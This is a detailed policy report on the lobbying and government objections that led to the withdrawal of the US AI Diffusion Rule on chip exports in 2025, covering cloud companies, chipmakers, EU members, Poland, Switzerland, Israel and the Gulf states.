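On 7 January the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), whose members include Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, asked the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, not to issue the rule in the administration's last days. Freifeld of Reuters reported that the council called the limits arbitrary and expected them to hand the global market to competitors.

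ITI, the Semiconductor Industry Association and four other groups then wrote to Biden on 13 January, asking him to stop publishing last-minute regulations (NFTC, *Export Controls Rulemaking*, 2025). They acknowledged that the AI Diffusion Rule had come out earlier that day, but they could still hope to stop an expected rule on high-bandwidth memory. In a statement the same day, the Computer & Communications Industry Association instead asked the incoming administration to review both the AI Diffusion Rule's contents and the way officials had written it (CCIA, 2025).

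After Trump took office, the requests became more specific. On 20 March TechNet (2025) wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, asking him to improve the rule. It wanted clear security standards in place of computing limits, and more chips for countries that signed security agreements with Washington. It also wanted to keep the exceptions for Tier 1 buyers and for manufacturing, as well as the flexibility on small purchases. TechNet praised the rule for sorting buyers by country instead of by how they would use the chips, whereas Glueck wanted a rule aimed at dangerous uses.

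### Microsoft, Amazon and Google

In January Microsoft said it was "confident" it could "comply fully" with the rule, according to EMEA Tribune's *Google calls for weakened copyright and export rules in AI policy proposal* (2025). Six weeks later its president, Brad Smith, wrote in *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep*, a post on the company's blog, that the rule would be a "gift to China's rapidly expanding AI sector" if officials left it unchanged.

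Smith asked the administration to remove the numerical caps and to stop placing American allies and partners in Tier 2, naming Switzerland, Poland, Greece, Singapore, India, Indonesia, Israel, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. He wanted to keep the security standards for data centres and the restrictions on how operators could use AI, and to give the Commerce Department more resources to enforce them.

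Microsoft had data centres in many of these countries and was building in the Emirates with G42. The week before, Smith had joined Poland's prime minister, Donald Tusk, in Warsaw to announce a $700 million expansion. He pointed out that the project would use electrical generators made in Indiana, a good example for an administration that was pressing Europe to buy American goods.

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, was mainly concerned about customers' confidence. As a universal validated end user, Microsoft could have expanded in Poland without using any of the country's cap, and Smith said that a "solid majority" of its computing power would stay in the United States anyway. But a Polish bank choosing a cloud provider for the next ten years might not study these details, though it would know that the United States had put Poland in the second tier.

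Microsoft's proposal also served its own interests. Without the caps, it could have built as much as it liked in Tier 2, while smaller rivals would still have had to pay to meet the security standards. But the proposal had merit because the standards dealt directly with diversion, whereas the caps also limited lawful customers.

Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, spoke on 27 February, the same day as Smith. Bloomberg's *Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia Urge Trump to Revise Chip Export Curbs* (2025) quotes him as worried about limits on countries that were "natural allies of the US". He said these countries would need more chips and that America would lose the business to other suppliers if it did not provide them. Amazon had a global cloud business and was one of Nvidia's biggest customers. In the quoted remarks, Jassy did not say whether he wanted the rule repealed or revised.

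Google objected on 13 March in *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025), its submission on the administration's planned AI strategy. The company supported the rule's security goals but said the rule put "disproportionate burdens on U.S. cloud service providers". It asked for simpler licensing and a better-equipped BIS, and promised a detailed analysis by the comment deadline of 15 May. The administration announced the rule's withdrawal two days before that deadline.

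### Why the largest clouds had less to lose

Universal validated end users did not have to compete for a share of any country's cap. They still faced limits, but these were percentages, so companies that already had more chips were allowed more.

CoreWeave, a newer American company that rents out AI chips, said in a statement to a Senate hearing in May that it had more than 250,000 GPUs at the end of 2024, in data centres in the United States and Europe (CoreWeave, 2025). If each counted as one H100, the 7 per cent limit would have allowed it 17,500 in any one Tier 2 country, about a third of the ordinary country cap. A company would have needed about 713,000 H100s for its percentage limit to equal the country cap.

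CoreWeave could instead have applied to become a national validated end user, with a much higher limit, but it would have needed a separate approval for each country. The company told the senators that uncertainty over regulation, including export controls, burdened newer and more specialised providers most.

Glueck also objected to the percentages. He divided 25 by 7 and said that the limits "effectively" shrank 143 Tier 2 countries to three and a half. But 3.57 is the minimum number of countries a company would have needed to use its full allowance, and it could have spread the chips across all 143.

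His stronger objection was that a company could send more chips abroad if it installed more in the United States, even for video games or accounting software. If a large cluster in Malaysia is dangerous, more gaming chips in Texas do not make it safer. The ratio makes sense only as a way to keep most computing power in the United States, which was one of the rule's aims.

The largest cloud companies might have gained from the rule, because it restricted their competitors more. Microsoft could have expanded in Warsaw under its own approval, while a Polish cloud company would have needed a share of Poland's cap or approval as a national validated end user. The Polish company also could not have used the Tier 1 exception for a site in Germany. Its customers might well have rented from Microsoft instead.

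According to Glueck, the rule's supporters in government claimed to be protecting large American clouds from global competition, and he replied that "we don't need a ride". He listed Oracle among the companies that could become universal validated end users, but its cloud was smaller than Amazon's, Microsoft's or Google's, so the same percentage limits would have allowed it fewer chips. That may be one reason Oracle fought the rule harder than they did.

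European technology companies objected on different grounds. Their trade association, DIGITALEUROPE (2025), argued in a comment dated 9 May that the United States and the European Union were close allies and had to share every part of the AI supply chain, from chips to applications.

### AMD and the other chip companies

Chip companies had no equivalent of the cloud companies' special status. If a cap stopped a Polish company from buying AMD's chips, AMD would lose the sale unless an American cloud company bought the chips to serve the same customers, and that cloud company might prefer Nvidia's chips or its own.

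In its comment of 15 April, the Semiconductor Industry Association accused BIS of designing the universal programme to create a "global oligopoly" at the expense of smaller American cloud companies. It warned that one large cloud company could use up a country's entire cap, and that companies would apply early, and for more chips than they needed, to block competitors. BIS had tried to discourage such applications by requiring a purchase order with each one.

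The association asked for a "significant rethink" and wanted BIS to replace the tiers with the country groups already in the export regulations. It complained that India and Luxembourg had the same cap and that more than twenty NATO allies were in Tier 2. (The correct number is 19.)

The association also pointed out that a chip may cross several borders during manufacturing, and that in some cases it would have counted against each country's cap. In its example, chips with a capacity of 0.9 million TPP would have counted as 2.7 million across the countries they passed through. The manufacturing exception would have prevented much of this, but the companion regulation of 16 January narrowed that exception for designers whom BIS had not approved. Nvidia was on the approved list, so the problem would mostly have affected smaller chip designers and the countries that package their chips.

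Some of the association's other complaints were about ordinary trade. The manufacturing exception covered production and storage but not repairs. The small-order exception excluded sales through distributors, even when the chipmaker knew who the final buyer was.

In its comment, the association pointed out that people could use AI computing power without having the chips, in ways that chip companies could not control. The comment did not name the cloud companies that rented out this computing power.

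AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, testified at a Senate hearing on 8 May. In her written statement, *Testimony for the Record* (Su, 2025), she asked for clear and consistent rules but did not call for repeal. She warned that partners without access to American technology would adopt alternatives that "may be less advanced today but will mature over time". This is a more careful version of Nvidia's argument about Chinese chips, because it does not depend on Huawei having had many chips to sell in 2025.

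Su went further when Ted Cruz, the committee's chairman, asked what should replace the rule. She supported rescinding it in favour of simpler controls, according to Tiber Creek Group's *Winning the AI Race* (2025), a summary of the hearing. This answer carried little political risk by then, because Cruz had opened the hearing by welcoming Trump's confirmation that he planned to rescind the rule, according to the transcript published by Lima-Strong (2025).

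OpenAI's Sam Altman and CoreWeave's Michael Intrator gave similar answers. Smith, the fourth witness, still argued for revising the rule. In his written testimony, *Winning the AI race* (Smith, 2025), he again asked the administration to remove the caps and keep the security standards. Cruz mentioned Nvidia's view that American chips should be available everywhere, but all four witnesses accepted some limits on exports.

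### What they asked for and what they got

| Company or group | Main interest | Request |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Cloud and software | Withdraw the rule, then publish a proposal for comment |
| Microsoft | Cloud | End the caps and move allies out of Tier 2, but keep the security standards |
| Amazon | Cloud | Reconsider the limits on allied countries |
| Google | Cloud | Reduce the burden on US cloud companies and simplify licensing |
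| AMD | Chips | Rescind the rule and adopt simpler controls |
| Semiconductor Industry Association | Chips | Rethink the rule and use the existing country groups |
| TechNet | Technology companies generally | Revise the rule but keep several of its exceptions |

Morrison Foerster reported that BIS announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the whole rule, which was more than Microsoft and TechNet had asked for. BIS dropped the caps, as Microsoft had wanted, but also the security standards that the company had wanted to keep.

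Oracle got the withdrawal it wanted, but not the consultation it had also sought. The November 2026 replacement was another interim final rule, so companies again had no published proposal to comment on before it took effect. The new rule returned to the existing country groups, as the Semiconductor Industry Association had asked, but it added a licence requirement aimed at the cloud business, covering data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies.

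## Objections from governments

Foreign governments resented the AI Diffusion Rule's tiers as much as its caps. BIS had published a list showing how far Washington trusted each country, without explaining individual placements. Poland and Switzerland had further cause for annoyance because the draft that Oracle criticised in December 2024 had listed both as favoured partners. Some governments protested publicly, while others asked to join Tier 1 or worked on their own deals.

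### The split in the European Union

BIS put ten of the 27 EU members in Tier 1 and the other 17 in Tier 2. The Tier 2 members were Austria, Greece, Luxembourg, Portugal and all 13 countries that had joined since 2004 (European Parliament, *US export controls of AI chips*, 2025).

The rule clashed with the EU's single market, in which a German company can sell to a customer in Poland as freely as to one in Germany. A German company that resold a server containing H100s to a Polish one would have needed a US licence or an exception, because the sale would have been a re-export to a Tier 2 country.

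The European Commission responded on the day BIS released the rule. In the *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič*, the commissioners responsible for technology and trade said that the EU should be able to buy advanced chips "without limitations". They called the EU an economic opportunity for the United States, "not a security risk". They said they had already complained to Biden's officials and looked forward to talking to Trump's.

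The foreign ministers of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania protested in a joint statement published by the Lithuanian Ministry of Foreign Affairs, warning of "artificial divisions in the EU Single Market". Members of the European Parliament made the same complaint in a question to the Commission and scheduled a debate for 11 February, without a vote on a resolution.

Although the controls worried others in Europe, Philippe Notton, who runs the European processor company SiPearl, called them "very good news" in Science Business' *European AI ecosystem worried about new US export restrictions*. He hoped they would push politicians to invest in European chips.

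### Poland's protest

Poland objected strongly to a limit it was unlikely to reach. PISM's *U.S. Imposes Export Restrictions on Advanced Integrated Circuits* (2025), an analysis from a Warsaw foreign-policy institute, estimated that the country had about 5,000 advanced GPUs, a tenth of what the cap would let it import by the end of 2027. Dariusz Standerski, the deputy minister for digital affairs, acknowledged that Poland would use less than 10 per cent of the limit in 2025, according to CIJ Europe's *US chip import limit challenges Poland's long-term tech planning* (2025).

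He was more worried about planning, because the caps ran only to 2027 and a new administration might "arrange the world completely differently" (quoted in Small Wars Journal, 2025). A ministry ordering a supercomputer several years ahead needs to know whether it will be able to buy the chips. PISM also expected the percentage limits on American cloud companies to slow their building in Poland, and thought 50,000 GPUs would be too few in the long run for Polish companies to create leading models.

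Much of the anger in Poland was about its status as an ally. Krzysztof Gawkowski, the deputy prime minister, said the decision showed that Washington "does not understand that it has a loyal ally", according to PAP's *Poland seeks clarity on US AI chip export restrictions* (2025). His ministry said that nobody had consulted it, although the White House had described months of discussions with foreign governments. Within two days of the rule's release, the Polish embassy had asked for an explanation and a deputy foreign minister had spoken to the American ambassador. The United States promised consultations.

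The explanation apparently never came. Standerski later said that the outgoing administration had been unable to give a specific reason for Poland's placing.

The Polish government then took its case to Trump's team. PISM had advised it to do this during the comment period and to work with American companies that opposed the rule, including Nvidia. On 6 February, Standerski told a parliamentary committee that the new US government would review feedback from Poland, other countries and companies until 15 May, according to Polish Radio's *Poland challenges U.S. chip export restrictions as consultations continue* (2025). That month, Gawkowski raised the matter with Vice President JD Vance at the AI Action Summit in Paris. Standerski called the talks with the new administration "very constructive" and saw "a big chance" of a move to Tier 1, according to the Reuters story carried in GrayCyan's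 *Poland hopes Trump will reverse Biden-era AI chip restrictions*.

Moving Poland to Tier 1 would have satisfied its government and left the rest of the rule in place. Nvidia would have gained much less, since Poland was a small market and the governments planning the largest purchases would still have faced caps.

### Switzerland and Israel seek better terms

The Swiss economics minister, Guy Parmelin, was also puzzled. "Are they security concerns? Is it to slow down development in Switzerland?" he asked in an interview quoted in Swissinfo's *Switzerland caught in middle of US-China race for AI dominance*. He avoided the question when the interviewer asked whether Washington had first listed Switzerland as trustworthy and then removed it, according to Digitec's *Fewer AI chips for Switzerland*. CSIS suggested that the country's long-standing neutrality might explain its placing under the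 rule.

Switzerland was closer to its limit than Poland. Its Alps supercomputer, which opened in autumn 2024, uses 10,752 Nvidia Grace Hopper chips. Each contains a GPU about as powerful as an H100, so one such machine would use about a fifth of the cap. CH++, a Swiss non-profit that promotes science and technology, calculated that the cap would cover about 16,500 of the latest chips and that the country's 20 largest companies could easily use 60 per cent of them. The rule did not immediately threaten Alps, but its operators were considering an upgrade between 2028 and 2032 and could not tell what limits they would face, because BIS had not set caps for those years.

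On 5 March 2025 the Swiss government's trade office, the State Secretariat for Economic Affairs, hired the Washington law firm Akin Gump for $30,000 a month. The contract is public because American law requires firms that lobby for foreign governments to register. In its filing, Akin Gump (2025) agreed to lobby the US government to make Switzerland "a 'Tier 1' country". The firm would identify the right Trump officials and members of Congress, meet them with or without Swiss officials, and draft comments on the rule.

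The trade office confirmed the contract in April, as Swissinfo's *Switzerland hires US lobby firm to secure access to AI chips* reported. By then the office had a more urgent problem, because Trump had just announced a 31 per cent tariff on Swiss goods. Its director was in Washington for talks that week. Akin Gump's monthly fee did not cover legal advice on tariffs, which the firm offered at a 20 per cent discount on its hourly rate.

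Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, raised the restrictions during a visit to Washington in February. Globes' *Trump administration reaffirms AI chip restrictions on Israel* reports that he discussed them with Howard Lutnick, Trump's choice for commerce secretary, instead of raising them with Trump, as people had expected him to do. Netanyahu said afterwards that the Americans planned to take Israel off the restricted list. Globes was doubtful and expected Washington to ask for something in return, such as Israeli laws to stop technology leaking to China, or to include the chips in a wider Middle East agreement.

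The newspaper thought the absence of such laws was also the likely reason for Israel's placement. The United States had been asking for these laws since 2021. An earlier Israeli government had begun work on a technology agreement that would have covered export restrictions and investment screening, but that government fell before signing it, and its successor gave the matter low priority.

Most Israeli companies could have stayed within the small-order exception, but the defence ministry was worried and sped up its chip purchases before the compliance date. Colonel Elad Dvir, who headed the ministry's AI branch, told members of parliament that Israel was "moving away from defense independence".

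### Countries with large data-centre plans

The caps mattered far more to countries planning gigawatts of data centre capacity. According to CSIS, Blackwell chips need up to 130 kilowatts per rack, and an Nvidia GB200 rack holds 72 of them. A country that used its whole cap to buy about 22,000 B200s could have filled some 305 racks, drawing about 40 megawatts. The table shows the plans that CSIS thought were at risk, based largely on data from SemiAnalysis.

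| Country | Planned capacity | Larger or later projects |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysia | About 3.5 GW by 2027 | |
| India | About 3 GW | Reliance's 3 GW campus in Jamnagar |
| United Arab Emirates | 406 MW from G42 and its affiliate Khazna | 5 GW across the Middle East, also from G42 and Khazna |
| Saudi Arabia | Small confirmed capacity | 3 GW that Google was considering |
| Indonesia | Up to 500 MW at one campus | |
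| Brazil | Over 350 MW at one campus in São Paulo | A proposed 4.75 GW "AI City" |

CSIS expected Malaysia to suffer most. The country had only 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity in 2023 but was on course to have the third most in the world by 2026. Operators had designed nearly half of their planned 2027 capacity for Nvidia's best AI chips, and the chips allowed under Malaysia's cap would have filled only 2 or 3 per cent of that half. Nvidia had a direct interest in Malaysia through a $4.3 billion partnership with the Malaysian conglomerate YTL.

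Malaysian operators had other ways to get chips, but all had drawbacks. A company approved in time as a national validated end user could have filled about 250 megawatts by 2027. CSIS noted that developers borrow heavily and count on renting out the space quickly, so even a short delay could leave them with loan payments and empty racks. Older chips would not have solved the problem, because owners had already paid for cooling and power that those chips don't need. CSIS therefore expected many owners to lease their buildings to large American cloud companies, whose chips did not count against the cap. Some of those companies faced their own limits, and CSIS thought Oracle's planned $6.5 billion investment in Malaysia would probably take it over the 7 per cent limit for a single country.

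American officials wanted to prevent some of the business that the rule threatened in Malaysia, because it would give Chinese companies access to American chips. ByteDance was expected to lease 628 megawatts there by 2027, about 18 per cent of the planned total, which Malaysia considered legitimate trade. Much of the remaining demand might have moved to Australia, which was in Tier 1 and had about three gigawatts planned.

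India's data-centre plans were almost as large as Malaysia's, but American cloud companies were behind more of them, which gave India some protection. The Jamnagar project was more exposed. Mukesh Ambani's company Reliance planned to spend $20–30 billion on it and to use Nvidia's Blackwell chips. Singapore had less new construction to lose because an electricity shortage already limited building there. In 2024 its government promised 300 megawatts of extra data-centre capacity. CSIS predicted that India and the Gulf states would publicly accept the limits but privately resent them.

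CSIS listed the United Arab Emirates among the countries that might benefit from the rule, because G42 had already done much of what BIS now required as part of its deal with Microsoft. But the UAE's five-gigawatt ambitions far exceeded the rule's quotas.

The Emirati embassy was also a client of Akin Gump. Akin Gump's *Supplemental Statement* (2025), which covers January to June, lists many emails that the firm sent to congressional offices and White House staff from late January onwards, asking for meetings about "AI and MGX", an Abu Dhabi investment company. The firm also arranged to discuss G42 with staff of the House committee on China. These descriptions are too vague to show whether anyone discussed the caps. They do show that the Emirates was promoting its companies and its relationship with Washington, whereas Switzerland had paid the firm to change its tier. In May 2025 the Emirates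 obtained a chip deal of its own.

### How governments received the withdrawal

BIS gave the governments' complaint as one of its reasons when it announced the withdrawal on 13 May, saying the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". AP's *Trump administration rescinds rule limiting AI chip exports to foreign markets* described the decision as a response to complaints from technology companies and other countries. The meetings with Vance and Lutnick confirm that Trump's officials had heard such complaints, but it is harder to tell how much weight the officials gave them.

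The Commission welcomed the news and repeated almost word for word its January statement about an economic opportunity and not a security risk. Israel's finance minister, Bezalel Smotrich, praised the change in chip policy, according to Israel National News. Akin Gump's work for Switzerland ended on 30 June.

Poland's embassy thanked the Trump administration the same night. Its foreign minister, Radosław Sikorski, said he had discussed the rule with Secretary of State Marco Rubio and was glad Rubio had listened. In the same interview, quoted in PAP's *US to scrap restrictions on advanced chips exports to Poland*, he called the affair "a storm in a teacup" and said the quota had been five times what Poland needed.

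Even so, Polish politicians competed for credit for the rule's withdrawal. Gawkowski pointed to the government's months of lobbying. Karol Nawrocki, a presidential candidate who had recently met Trump, said he had urged White House officials to reverse the rule, a claim that an opinion article in The Washington Times (2025) recounted with approval. In *US to lift AI chip export restrictions for Poland and other allies* (2025), Polish Radio's Washington correspondent dismissed Nawrocki's claim and recalled an April Reuters report that Trump saw access to chips as a bargaining tool in trade talks.

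The EU soon had to bargain, and in a joint trade statement in August 2025 it said it planned to buy $40 billion worth of American AI chips and would adopt security requirements "in line with those of the United States". The United States promised only to "endeavor to facilitate" the exports once those requirements were in place, according to Export Compliance Daily's *US-EU Trade Framework Includes Export Control, Chip Purchase Commitments* (2025). This arrangement resembles the AI Diffusion Rule's offer to double the cap of any country that signed a security agreement. The main gain for Poland and the Baltic states was that the new terms applied equally to all 27 EU members.

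The withdrawal also left open whether Washington regarded Europe as a safe partner. In June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend two of its AI models on national security grounds, and the Commission had to determine how this affected European users. Virkkunen again insisted that Europe was not a security risk, as The Star's *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'* (2026) reported. She also used the dispute to argue for laws that would make the EU less dependent on American technology.

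Governments outside the EU had even less to rely on. Steptoe's *The Diffusion Rule Is Retired, but AI Remains in Geopolitical Crosshairs*, a law firm's commentary, predicted that separate deals between governments would replace the tiers, and warned that a patchwork of terms could make diversion to China easier. Such deals suited the Emirates, which had money to invest and a US president willing to negotiate with it. When the cap ended, countries with less to offer also lost a published quota and an application procedure. Ordinary buyers in Malaysia and Singapore could import chips without a licence only until November 2026, when BIS extended the licence requirement to both countries, as Morrison Foerster reported.

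## How the Trump administration decided to withdraw the rule

Donald Trump took office on 20 January 2025, 115 days before companies had to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule. For most of that time his officials talked about rewriting the rule, and some wanted tougher chip controls than Biden's. They did not decide to drop the rule until some time between the end of April and the second week of May. No public record shows who made the final decision or when, so any account depends on officials' statements and what unnamed people told reporters.

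### Who had authority over the rule

On his first day back in office, Trump signed the "America First Trade Policy" memorandum, which ordered a review of export controls. The memorandum assigned the review to the commerce secretary and the secretary of state, according to Senator Maria Cantwell in *Cantwell Opening Remarks During Howard Lutnick’s Nomination Hearing for Secretary of Commerce*. Howard Lutnick, Trump's choice for commerce secretary, therefore became formally responsible for the rule once the Senate confirmed him.

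The head of BIS, who reported to Lutnick, would have to write any new version of the rule. Trump nominated Jeffrey Kessler, a trade lawyer who had worked at the Commerce Department during Trump's first term. The Senate confirmed him by 54 votes to 45 on 13 March, according to Congress.wiki. By then, almost half of the 115 days had passed.

David Sacks, a technology investor who advised Trump on AI and cryptocurrency, spoke for the White House on AI but had no power to issue or cancel export regulations. Several people on the National Security Council, which coordinates policy between departments, were wary of sending chips abroad. One of them, David Feith, wanted tighter limits. In early April, Trump fired Feith and five other council officials on the advice of Laura Loomer, a right-wing activist who questioned their commitment to his agenda. Loomer's complaint was not about chips, but the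 firings weakened the side that favoured strict controls and probably gave Sacks more influence.

### Three months without a decision

At his confirmation hearing on 29 January, Lutnick attacked DeepSeek for relying on Nvidia's chips. If Chinese companies wanted to compete, he said, they should "stop using our tools to compete with us", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick Vows Stronger Curbs, Saying DeepSeek Isn’t ‘Above Board’* (2025). But when Cantwell asked him in writing what would happen to the AI Diffusion Rule, Lutnick (2025) replied in *Democratic Questions for the Record* that he could not predict the outcome before his confirmation, and he referred her to Trump's memorandum.

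Kessler went a little further in written answers to Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate banking committee, after his own hearing on 27 February. He said that he had "concerns about the AI Diffusion Rule" and would consider "more effective, less burdensome ways to address the problem". He also wrote that export controls should keep the most advanced AI technology away from America's adversaries "wherever located", which was close to the Biden administration's reason for regulating data centres in third countries.

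Warren also asked Kessler to keep the requirement that American companies have at least half of their AI computing power in the United States. He said he favoured policies to "incentivize" building there but did not promise to keep the requirement. When she asked whether tariffs could help stop other countries from selling to China, he said yes.

Others in the administration were meanwhile working on stricter controls. *Trump team seeks to toughen Biden’s chip controls over China* (Hawkins, Koc and Leonard, 2025) reported on 24 February that officials had met their Japanese and Dutch counterparts about restrictions on engineers at Tokyo Electron and ASML, which make chip-manufacturing equipment. These talks had little to do with the caps on countries such as Poland, but they made a general retreat from chip controls look unlikely.

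On 18 March Lutnick told a BIS conference that the administration would "try to bring export controls into those trade deals". He wanted more trading partners to adopt licensing rules like the American ones, according to Export Compliance Daily (2025). He said countries that refused for the sake of money would be selling their souls. He also brought up chip smuggling again, complaining that people had redirected American chips to China for profit, as Shepardson of Reuters reported. Lutnick wanted to use trade deals to spread export controls, but within six weeks officials were reportedly considering the reverse, using access to chips to get better trade deals.

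### Pressure from Congress

Republicans in Congress disagreed about the rule. On 3 February, Warren, a Democrat, and Hawley, a Republican, wrote to Lutnick listing steps to tighten controls on China. The first was to strengthen the AI Diffusion Rule. Warren repeated the request to Kessler on 26 February, in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2025). She asked him to keep the worldwide licence requirement and to make sure American companies did not move cutting-edge AI development abroad.

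The best-known request for withdrawal came in the second week of April from seven Republican senators: Pete Ricketts, Roger Wicker, Thom Tillis, Markwayne Mullin, Ted Budd, Eric Schmitt and Tommy Tuberville. They asked Lutnick to withdraw the rule and propose an alternative before 15 May. In their letter, which Wicker's office reproduced in *Wicker, Colleagues Send Letter Calling for Reform to Biden AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), they called the rule a "rushed midnight rule" that would be hard for companies to follow and for the government to enforce. They also objected to Israel's place in Tier 2.

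The senators mainly argued, as Nvidia and Oracle had, that buyers limited by the caps would turn to cheap Chinese chips. They added that technology companies in Tier 2 countries might build their own AI systems outside the reach of American export controls. They also misstated the rule, writing that only Tier 1 countries would have access to American technology, when Tier 2 countries could still have imported chips within their caps.

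Two House Republicans, Rich McCormick and Scott Franklin, wrote to Lutnick on 30 April, the same day Huang appealed in Washington for new rules. They asked Lutnick to withdraw the rule or make "fundamental changes to its structure" (Representative McCormick's office, 2025). They feared that Chinese suppliers would win markets around the world, as they had with 5G mobile-phone technology. They also argued that lost foreign sales would leave American chip companies with less money to develop new products.

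McCormick and Franklin called the regulation "B.I.S. Rule 00636", the number Nvidia had used in its lobbying report five days earlier. They may have been talking to the company, or they and Nvidia may just have looked up the rule separately in the Federal Register.

The rule had opponents in both parties. At a Senate hearing on 8 May, Ted Cruz said that he and Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, had urged the Biden administration not to adopt it, according to MeriTalk. But the lawmakers who wrote to Lutnick in April all wanted a new policy of some kind, and none asked for an open-ended period without one. When Ricketts welcomed the planned withdrawal on 7 May, he also offered to help with a new rule (Senator Pete Ricketts's office, 2025).

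### The plan to replace the tiers with agreements

By late April, officials had an alternative in mind. Freifeld, in *Trump officials eye changes to Biden era AI chip export rules*, cited three people who said that the administration might replace the tiers with a global licensing system based on agreements between governments. Wilbur Ross, commerce secretary in Trump's first term, confirmed on the record that some people were pushing to eliminate the tiers. He called the plan "a work in progress".

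The Biden rule already allowed such agreements. The law firm Jenner & Block explained that a Tier 2 country could raise its cap by reaching an understanding with Washington. A country that refused would have kept its original cap. Both sides knew in advance what an agreement would offer, and the terms mostly concerned export controls and security.

Without tiers and caps, a foreign government would have no guaranteed amount of advanced chips, and its whole supply could depend on a deal. American negotiators could ask for anything in return, including lower tariffs, investment in the United States or purchases of American goods. They could also offer one country better terms than its neighbour without having to publish a reason.

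In April 2025, for example, Swiss officials were trying to avoid a 31 per cent tariff while a lobbying firm tried to get the country into Tier 1. Under the Biden rule, they could discuss the tariff knowing that Swiss buyers would still be able to import about 50,000 H100s by the end of 2027. Under the reported plan, the chips would have been part of the same negotiation as the tariff, and the Swiss might have had to give something up to get any. One of Freifeld's sources said the structure would probably tie in with Trump's strategy of making trade deals country by country.

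This kind of leverage works only if buyers have no good alternative, and the senators said that China offered one. If they were right, a government that disliked Washington's terms could have gone to Huawei, so Washington could not have gotten much in return for its chips. The caps would have driven away fewer customers than the senators feared if access to American chips was a powerful bargaining tool. Kessler's estimate that Huawei could make only about 200,000 AI chips in 2025 suggests that the American position was strong, at least that year.

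The plan could have tightened parts of the rule as well as relaxing others. Officials had been saying for months that they wanted a rule that was "stronger but simpler". One source told Freifeld that they were considering cutting the small-order exception from about 1,700 H100s to 500. At CSIS's figure of $25,000 a chip, that would have lowered the largest order allowed without a licence from more than $40 million to $12.5 million. Anthropic had asked for a lower limit in its comment the same week.

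Separate agreements might not have been simpler. Some experts told Freifeld that the agreements would make the system more complicated, and an exporter that sold to forty countries might have had to follow forty sets of terms.

### The leak of 7 May

On 29 April, Freifeld's sources described the plans as unsettled. On 7 May, Bloomberg reported that the administration would not enforce the rule when the compliance date arrived. The repeal was "not yet final", according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump to Rescind Global Chip Curbs, Prep New AI Restrictions* (2025), and officials were still drafting their own version, which would probably rely on direct negotiations with countries such as the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. They had not decided what to do about the controls on model weights.

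BIS confirmed the same day that it planned to replace the rule. A spokesperson called it "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised a much simpler one. Axios' *Trump to scrap Biden's "AI diffusion rule" Thursday in win for chipmakers* (2025) predicted a formal announcement on 8 May and new guidance within a few months, possibly as an executive order. The formal announcement came on 13 May.

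Nvidia's shares rose by about 3 per cent on the news. The company thanked the administration for its "new direction on AI policy" and said America had a once-in-a-generation opportunity "with the AI Diffusion Rule revoked". The rule was still legally in effect, however. BIS announced its withdrawal on 13 May 2025 and formally repealed most of it in November 2026.

Other officials then spoke more openly. Cruz told the hearing on 8 May that Trump had confirmed the plan. By 9 May Sacks had posted on X that "to win the AI race, the AI diffusion rule must go" (Klimasinska, 2025, *AI Diffusion Rule Must Go, Trump Administration Says*).

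The compliance date of 15 May helps to explain why officials acted before they had a replacement. If they had waited, exporters would have needed licences or certificates for sales to most of the world, and BIS would have had to start running quotas that it intended to abolish. Companies would have spent money complying with a system that would last only a few months. The administration could have postponed the date instead, but that would have kept the tiers as official policy while Trump was visiting two of the countries that most resented them.

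### Trump's visit to the Gulf

Trump toured Saudi Arabia, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates from 13 to 16 May, and the rule's compliance date was 15 May. Axios reported that Saudi Arabia and the Emirates had been lobbying hard for looser restrictions before the deadline. The Emirates had pledged to invest up to $1.4 trillion in American technology and infrastructure over ten years, and Bloomberg Law reported that this pledge had helped their case in Washington.

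The rule would have been an obstacle to the deals Trump wanted to announce. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, estimated that the deals could allow the two countries to import more than a million chips. Even with a doubled cap, the rule would have allowed licenses for only about 44,000 of Nvidia's B200s per country by the end of 2027.

At an investment forum in Riyadh on 13 May, Sacks said that the rule had "literally restricted the diffusion" of American technology, according to Maccioni, Saba and colleagues of Reuters. He said that it was originally meant to keep chips out of countries of concern, never to capture friends and allies, and that there was no such risk with "a friend like Saudi Arabia". He did not mention the rule's other aim of keeping the largest training clusters in the United States and closely allied countries. A huge data centre in Riyadh would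 have conflicted with that aim even if no chip ever reached China.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, thought diplomatic concerns had played an important part in the reversal. It noted that on the day of the BIS announcement, Bloomberg reported negotiations to let Saudi Arabia and the Emirates import large numbers of chips from Nvidia and AMD. The timing is strong evidence that officials had the Gulf in mind, but it doesn't prove that the Gulf trip caused the withdrawal. Officials had been criticising the rule since February, and the May deadline would have forced a decision anyway. They could also have exempted the two Gulf states without dropping the caps on about 150 countries.

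Some White House officials did not share Sacks's confidence in the Gulf states. Middle East Eye, citing one source, reported that National Security Council officials had tried to play down the Emirati stop because the country's perceived ties to China frustrated them. The council's spokesman, James Hewitt, told Axios that American leadership in AI and keeping technology from adversaries were "not mutually exclusive" (*Trump's AI deals in Gulf stir China fears back home*, 2025).

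Exports of AI chips to Saudi Arabia and the Emirates had required licences since 2023, and still did after the rule was withdrawn. Just Security, a law and policy journal, noted that approvals were slow and that Commerce did not authorise exports of 35,000 Blackwell processors to G42 and the Saudi company Humain until November 2025. It added that these approvals came after the Emirati national security adviser had bought a half-billion-dollar stake in a cryptocurrency business connected with Trump. No public evidence ties that purchase to the decision on the AI Diffusion Rule.

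### The announcement of 13 May

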